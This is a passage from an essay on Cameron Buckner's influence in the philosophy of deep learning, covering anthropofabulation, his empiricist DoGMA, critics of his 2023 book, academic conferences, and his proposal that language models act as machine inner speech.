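According to Freiesleben, Buckner thinks we can learn something new from such patterns about natural kinds, which are categories that exist independently of human goals, such as the chemical elements. If a pattern that people have never noticed reliably predicts something, our list of natural kinds may be incomplete. But the pattern could also be an artefact of how the network processes images, like lens flare in a photograph. Success on similar photographs can't show which it is, because artefacts can be regular too. A better test would be whether the pattern still predicts anything in pictures from different cameras, or helps with tasks other than labelling.

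Florian Boge reached a partly similar view in 2023. Boge denies that networks learn concepts and says they develop "functional concept proxies", which function like a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning. Some of these proxies could correspond to scientific concepts that people don't have. However, Boge and Buckner both draw on Ilyas's experiment, so their agreement may come from shared evidence rather than Buckner's influence. Duede is less hopeful, and concludes from the same line of research that a network may predict well without its internal states having coherent meanings.

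### Anthropofabulation

The clearest reference to anthropofabulation is in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, which one of Buckner's collaborators co-wrote. In it, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways of underrating language models. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is treating a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something incidental may have caused the failure.

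In one study, for instance, people matched verbs to their subjects better than language models did in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Buckner had criticised the same kind of mismatch in tests comparing children with chimpanzees.

Too little computation can also be the incidental obstacle. One experimental model refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds the model preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. A test that allowed only a few rounds would have missed this ability.

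The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, means dismissing a model's success because the model achieved it differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one unlike the human method. They would not say this of a model that looks up memorised sums, because it would fail on new ones.

In a footnote, they say that mechanistic chauvinism "resembles" anthropofabulation, because both can set a standard that nothing non-human could meet. Anthropofabulation concerns how people define mental terms and how well they think humans perform, while mechanistic chauvinism concerns the process behind a performance. The two biases therefore need different remedies. Testing people can correct an inflated view of human performance, but it won't persuade someone who admits that the model did better than people and objects only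 to its method. To answer that objection, researchers have to look inside the model and find out whether the method works in general.

Millière and Rathkopf compare their idea with Buckner's rather than build on his, though they also cite his 2021 paper when they warn against fighting one bias with another. Millière co-wrote the surveys with Buckner, so the footnote is weak evidence that the term has spread.

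The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reaches some of the same conclusions without using the term or citing Buckner. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her write-up of a keynote talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, she recommends that AI researchers learn from experiments on babies and animals, and credits the psychologist Michael Frank with this framing. One of her six principles is to separate what a system can do from what a particular test allows it to show. However, she worries more about overrating machines, and her first principle is to beware of seeing human qualities in them.

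Mitchell and Millière disagree about what one experiment shows. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what is the analogous change to pqrs?" When they scrambled the alphabet, the models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Mitchell concludes that the models' skill was fragile. Millière and Rathkopf prefer a reply by Taylor Webb and colleagues, who argue that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. As Buckner recommends, both sides compare the models with people who took the test rather than with an ideal. But Mitchell shows that researchers can get this practice directly from psychology, so the practice alone is not evidence of Buckner's influence.

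### The DoGMA and the 2023 book

The fullest discussions of the DoGMA come from critics of Buckner's book, who assess the idea rather than use it in their own work. Some newer researchers have also shown interest in it. The programme of PhAI (2025), a conference on the philosophy of AI, lists a poster by Rokas Vaičiulis on empirical knowledge in the accounts of Buckner and Matteo Pasquinelli.

Rushing and Herrmann's (2025) *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, is mostly favourable. They praise the book's explanations of algorithms and its treatment of empiricism and nativism as a spectrum. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who favours the most general learning methods and large amounts of data, is at one end, and Jerry Fodor is at the other. The DoGMA is on Sutton's side of the middle, with several general faculties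 instead of one master algorithm. Rushing and Herrmann also approve of the argument behind anthropofabulation, though they don't use the word.

Their main complaint about the DoGMA is that it is too imprecise to test. Buckner discusses Marcus's formula for the rival positions but offers no formal version of his own. The DoGMA can be placed in Marcus's formula as a position with almost no innate knowledge and rich algorithms, but this doesn't help much because it sets no limit on what the algorithms may contain. A sharper version seems possible. For example, if memory is a general faculty, removing a network's memory module should harm its performance on many unrelated tasks, whereas removing a geometry module should mainly harm spatial ones. But someone would have to say in advance which tasks count as unrelated, and empiricists and nativists already disagree about that.

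Rushing and Herrmann also doubt that the history of philosophy gives engineers much guidance. In the chapter on memory, Buckner sets aside Ibn Sina's mistakes about the brain and keeps the idea that the mind processes information in increasingly abstract stages. Machine learning researchers already knew that, partly from cognitive science. Rushing and Herrmann find Buckner's proposal to give machines moral feelings more novel, but say it needs more detail before anyone could use it. The proposal is modelled on how Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy thought sympathy grows out of a child's dependence on its carers.

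The best reply is that the history is meant to answer rationalist critics of deep learning. Buckner (2021) complained in *Imagination and the Prospects for Empiricist Artificial Intelligence* that these critics often attack a caricature of empiricism. He can answer them with an accurate account of Locke and Hume, even if it teaches engineers nothing new. This reply justifies much of the book, but not the subtitle, in which Buckner promises lessons about the future of AI.

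The reviewers also note that the book barely covers statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning succeeds. This omission may be less serious than it sounds. Freiesleben points out that the theory's standard theorems provide no guarantees for deep networks, because they can fit almost any data.

### Weiskopf on imagination

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf commented on the book at a 2024 session with Buckner and posted his comments on Words and Objects in February 2025. His comments concern two problems that Fodor raised for Hume. One is how an association leads from one thought to another, such as from the thought of a bell to the thought of food. The other is how the mind combines familiar ideas into new ones.

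Buckner uses generative adversarial networks to address the first problem. In these systems, one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Weiskopf objects that these networks solve a different problem. They can produce a picture of a bell from the category of bells, but Fodor wanted to know why the thought of food follows the thought of a bell. The present thought of a bell contains no record that bells and food went together in the past, so the imagination, as Hume describes it, could not find the connection by inspecting that thought.

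Buckner had framed the challenge more broadly in a 2022 blog post, *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, which listed four abilities that Fodor thought empiricists could not explain, beginning with producing examples of abstract categories. The networks address that first item, but Weiskopf raises a different problem. A better answer to him is that a network stores past associations in its connection strengths. The thought of a bell need not include a record of those associations, because training has changed how the network processes it. This explains how associations work without relying much on image generators or Hume's faculty of imagination. Weiskopf's point therefore weakens the book's historical claim more than its claim about what networks can do.

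On the second problem, Buckner wrote that DALL-E and similar image generators were perhaps the most impressive examples of compositionality in AI so far. Weiskopf answers by citing experiments, many of them on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture and that some image generators use. In one study, CLIP was right more than 92% of the time about single objects such as a red cube. With two objects of different colours, it scored 27% on its training examples and 31% on new ones. For relations such as "cube behind cylinder", it scored 27% on its training examples and zero on new ones. In another study, DALL-E 2 made 1,350 images from descriptions of simple relations, and human raters found that only 22% matched. It did well with "child touching a bowl" but poorly with "monkey touching an iguana", which suggests that it did best with familiar scenes.

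Weiskopf concludes that no known style of transformer seems likely to explain everyday human imagination. Even in 2025, the evidence was too narrow to support this conclusion, because the better results of caption-writing models in Part II suggest that the problem is how CLIP was trained rather than transformers in general. By late 2026, the results Weiskopf cites are also several generations out of date, and newer image generators follow simple prompts of this kind much more reliably.

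Weiskopf's other conceptual point uses one of Buckner's own requirements. If a network is to explain how people come to combine ideas, its training should resemble human experience. This point applies even if models score better, because engineers who adjust the training pictures until a model passes may improve the product without explaining anything about people. Language researchers have begun to meet Buckner's requirement with the BabyLM competition. A comparable test of imagination would need a model that learned from roughly what a child sees and hears.

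## Conferences, teaching, podcasts and public talks

A philosopher can shape a field in ways that citations don't measure. Conference organisers choose the questions and speakers, and teachers decide what students read. Invited speakers have less control, and an invitation mainly shows that the hosts thought their work was worth hearing. Buckner's record of such work on deep learning consists mostly of invited talks.

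### Teaching, grants and editorial work

In spring 2020, a few months after his first survey appeared, Buckner taught a graduate course at Houston called Philosophy of Deep Learning. The US National Science Foundation awarded him $139,360 for a 2020–21 project called "Understanding Deep Neural Networks". In October 2020 he spoke at a workshop on GPT-3 and human understanding that OpenAI, the model's developer, held jointly with New York University. His August 2024 CV lists this as an invited presentation. It also lists meetings he organised on animal cognition, the nature of cognition and the digital humanities, but none on deep learning.

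His teaching has stayed close to his research. The University of Florida's *Cameron Buckner, Ph.D* page lists a course on nativism and empiricism in AI, the main dispute in his 2023 book. His CV lists five doctoral students for whom he was a committee member or examiner, not the main supervisor. He was the external examiner for the thesis closest to his work, Konstantinos Voudouris's at Cambridge, on using comparative psychology to study AI. Because examiners judge a finished thesis, this shows that Cambridge considered him an expert but not that he influenced the work. Two of the other students were neuroengineers at Houston, one of whom worked on explainable deep networks for interpreting brain signals.

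Buckner has been an associate editor of *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* since 2021 and has served on the editorial board of *Philosophy of Science* since 2023. An associate editor usually has a say in which papers a journal publishes, which could matter a good deal in a young field. But both journals cover all of the philosophy of science, and editors' decisions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether he has used the position to help work on deep learning.

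### The 2023 New York conference

In March 2023, Ned Block and David Chalmers of New York University and Raphaël Millière, then at Columbia, organised a two-day conference called The Philosophy of Deep Learning. According to New York University's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* (2023), it focused on the philosophy of cognitive science rather than on ethics and safety. The topics included empiricism, which mental capacities deep networks have, whether a language model could really understand language, and what we can learn about human minds from networks and about networks from human minds.

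The evening before, six speakers debated whether language models need sensory grounding, some perceptual contact with the world, for meaning and understanding. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that they do, as did Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning. Ellie Pavlick, Gary Lupyan and Chalmers, a philosopher known for work on consciousness, argued that they don't. The speakers did not split along the usual disciplinary lines.

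Some of the conference talks addressed the same problem. According to the abstracts in the conference booklet, *The Philosophy of Deep Learning*, Anders Søgaard found that language models' representations became similar in structure to those of networks trained on images. This suggests that text alone can teach a model a good deal about how the meanings of words are related. Yoav Goldberg had objected that the training text includes computer code and tables, which might supply some grounding. Søgaard replied that simpler models of word meaning suggest these clues play only a minor part. Patrick Butlin had argued that a language model can't understand the word "skin", because only the word, and not skin itself, matters to its task, but he was less confident in this argument by the time of the conference.

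Buckner gave the first of the five main lectures, "Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning". He presented the DoGMA and argued, as in his 2023 book, that deep learning is not a return to behaviourism. He found evidence for moderate empiricism in the field's best-known systems and in its pioneers' position papers, but acknowledged that computer scientists had never systematically set out or defended the view. His evidence can therefore show that successful systems fit moderate empiricism, but it is weaker evidence that the view guided their builders.

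The conference counts against the claim that Buckner founded the philosophy of deep learning. Opening it was a sign of recognition, but Block, Chalmers and Millière chose the questions and the speakers. The recognition was also not entirely independent, since Millière published a joint survey with Buckner ten months later and Chalmers is listed as a referee on Buckner's 2024 CV. Other speakers brought their own research programmes. Jacqueline Harding, for example, proposed conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property, and these conditions are similar to the standard in Millière and Buckner's surveys. Buckner was one of several people building the field at the time, and he had started earlier than most.

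### Workshops at machine learning conferences

Buckner has also tried to bring philosophy to large machine learning conferences. The website for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), names him as one of nine organisers. It lists eight speakers, including Chalmers and Melanie Mitchell, and gives the dates as 6–7 December. The official NeurIPS (2025) programme for Sunday 7 December does not include the workshop, so Saturday is the only listed date on which it could have been held. The Sunday programme does include a workshop on interpreting cognition in deep networks, whose organisers include Pavlick but not Buckner.

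Much the same group planned a workshop for ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference. The workshop's site, *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), again lists Buckner as an organiser but gives no dates. The proposal seems to have been rejected, because the workshop is neither on the list of accepted workshops in Neu and Paquette's *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (2026) nor in the ICML (2026) programme for 11 July. Rejection would be weak evidence about its quality, because ICML received 247 proposals and had room for 44. Neu and Paquette, who made the selection, thought that about 70 would have made great workshops and admit that their own taste affected the final choice.

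ICML did accept another philosophy workshop, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026), and scheduled it for 11 July in Seoul. Buckner and Millière were two of the six invited speakers. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) lists Bernhard Schölkopf and Thomas Icard among the organisers, but not Buckner. In their description of the workshop, the organisers wrote that contact between philosophers and machine learning researchers was still "sparse and fragmented". If they are right, then as of 2026 philosophers of deep learning, including Buckner, had little influence on most of the people who build the networks.

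### Invited talks and podcasts

Scientists had nevertheless shown interest in Buckner's work for years. In early 2020, he lectured to a data science group at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and at a Vienna winter school on machine learning in physics. In 2021, he gave keynotes at a conference on computational neuroscience and at a symposium on explanation in neuroscience and AI. The invitations don't show whether his work changed how anyone did research.

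The number of talks is a poor measure of influence. Six of Buckner's invited lectures in 2024 took place in the Netherlands and Belgium between 18 June and 1 July, while he was a visiting professor at Eindhoven. A speaker who is already nearby is easier to invite, so these six invitations are weaker evidence of his influence than six from farther away would be.

Buckner has also discussed his work on the interview podcasts Brain Inspired, SCI PHI and the New Books Network. They can introduce his ideas to people who would not read a philosophy journal, but the hosts interview many guests and do not necessarily agree with them. His work on animals has received much more press attention. More than 100 news outlets covered his experiment with ravens, while the press section of his 2024 CV includes nothing about deep learning.

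### Language models as inner speech

Buckner defends deep learning against many of its critics, but he is more sceptical about whether language models have minds. In a draft chapter, *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, he writes that speculation about whether these models are themselves intelligent, rational or sentient has always seemed misplaced to him. He suggests building a language model into a larger system, where it would serve some of the functions that inner speech, or silently talking to oneself, serves in people.

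He begins with the shortcomings of language models. Buckner calls them "agent smoothies" because they have absorbed too much, learning from the writing of millions of people with conflicting views. They also have no lasting memories, stable goals or emotional reactions. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of the anger remains. This criticism applies to models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, and Buckner allows that it may not fit later ones.

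Young children often talk to themselves, and the psychologist Jean Piaget thought this was merely an immature attempt at conversation. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent inner speech. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoe uses the words to remember the order of the steps and to pay attention to the right part of the lace. There is some evidence that adults benefit too. Adults who had to repeat distracting sentences became worse at finding their bearings in tasks that required combining geometric information with other cues.

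Buckner then argues that a language model could play a similar part in a machine. It produces grammatical text one word at a time, using categories that people have found useful. Other components can take those words as input, so language can coordinate components that otherwise work quite differently. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a neural network could build slow, deliberate rule-following on top of fast pattern recognition. Networks at the time could do this only in toy problems, but Buckner thinks language models have brought the idea within reach.

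His evidence comes from systems that engineers have already built. In Google's Inner Monologue, one component describes a scene in words, a language model plans what a robot should do, and another component reports whether each action worked. All three add to the same running text. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system the reason for the failure, the language model generated a plan to find a lighter block.

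A system called Tree of Thoughts uses language to compare possible plans. Buckner's example is the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. The system writes down several possible first steps, judges which could still lead to 24, and continues from the most promising. Exploring up to five options at a time, it solved 74% of the problems, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone.

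Cédric Colas and colleagues built an agent that sets its own goals. In a text-only simulated kitchen, it combined tasks it had mastered into new ones, such as using all three types of potato in one dish. Buckner regards this as a step towards agency, because most earlier systems could pursue only the goals their programmers had given them.

These results show that language can coordinate the parts of a machine, but not that it works as inner speech does in people. An experiment by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman implies that a model can improve by writing out its reasoning even if the meaning of the words contributes nothing. The researchers trained language models to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. With the filler, the models scored between 94% and 100% on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without it. The benefit apparently came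 from the extra computation the dots allowed, and Buckner suggests that "um" may have a similar function in human speech. Inner Monologue is better evidence for Buckner, because its language model had to use the information in the text about the heavy block.

People also differ in how much inner speech they have. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan found that people who reported little inner speech did worse on tests of rhyming and verbal memory, but not significantly worse at switching between tasks. Buckner concludes that inner speech is only one of several ways to reason, alongside mental images, counting on fingers and other aids.

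Language models that plan in text and act through other software are now in everyday use, so Buckner was right that such systems were promising. However, much of the improvement has come from training the language models themselves further, which he expected to matter less than adding other faculties.

Buckner is sceptical about sentience in AI, but he still thinks artificial consciousness is worth studying. In June 2023 he gave a talk in Bochum called "Artificial consciousness worth studying in LLMs", and his proposal about inner speech suggests where to look. One theory of consciousness in his surveys with Millière requires a bottleneck, which a transformer alone seems to lack. A language model that coordinated many other components could provide one, so by that theory the larger system would be a better candidate for consciousness than the language model alone.

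Buckner does not claim that such a system would be conscious. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan objects that if inner speech is the experience of imagined sounds, it is hard to see how it could also carry the interpretation that other parts of the mind would need to use it. Buckner takes this objection seriously, but replies that deep networks are good at translating between formats such as text and images, so the components might interpret the words for themselves. He accepts that they might fail, in which case the system would need further components to monitor and control its reasoning.
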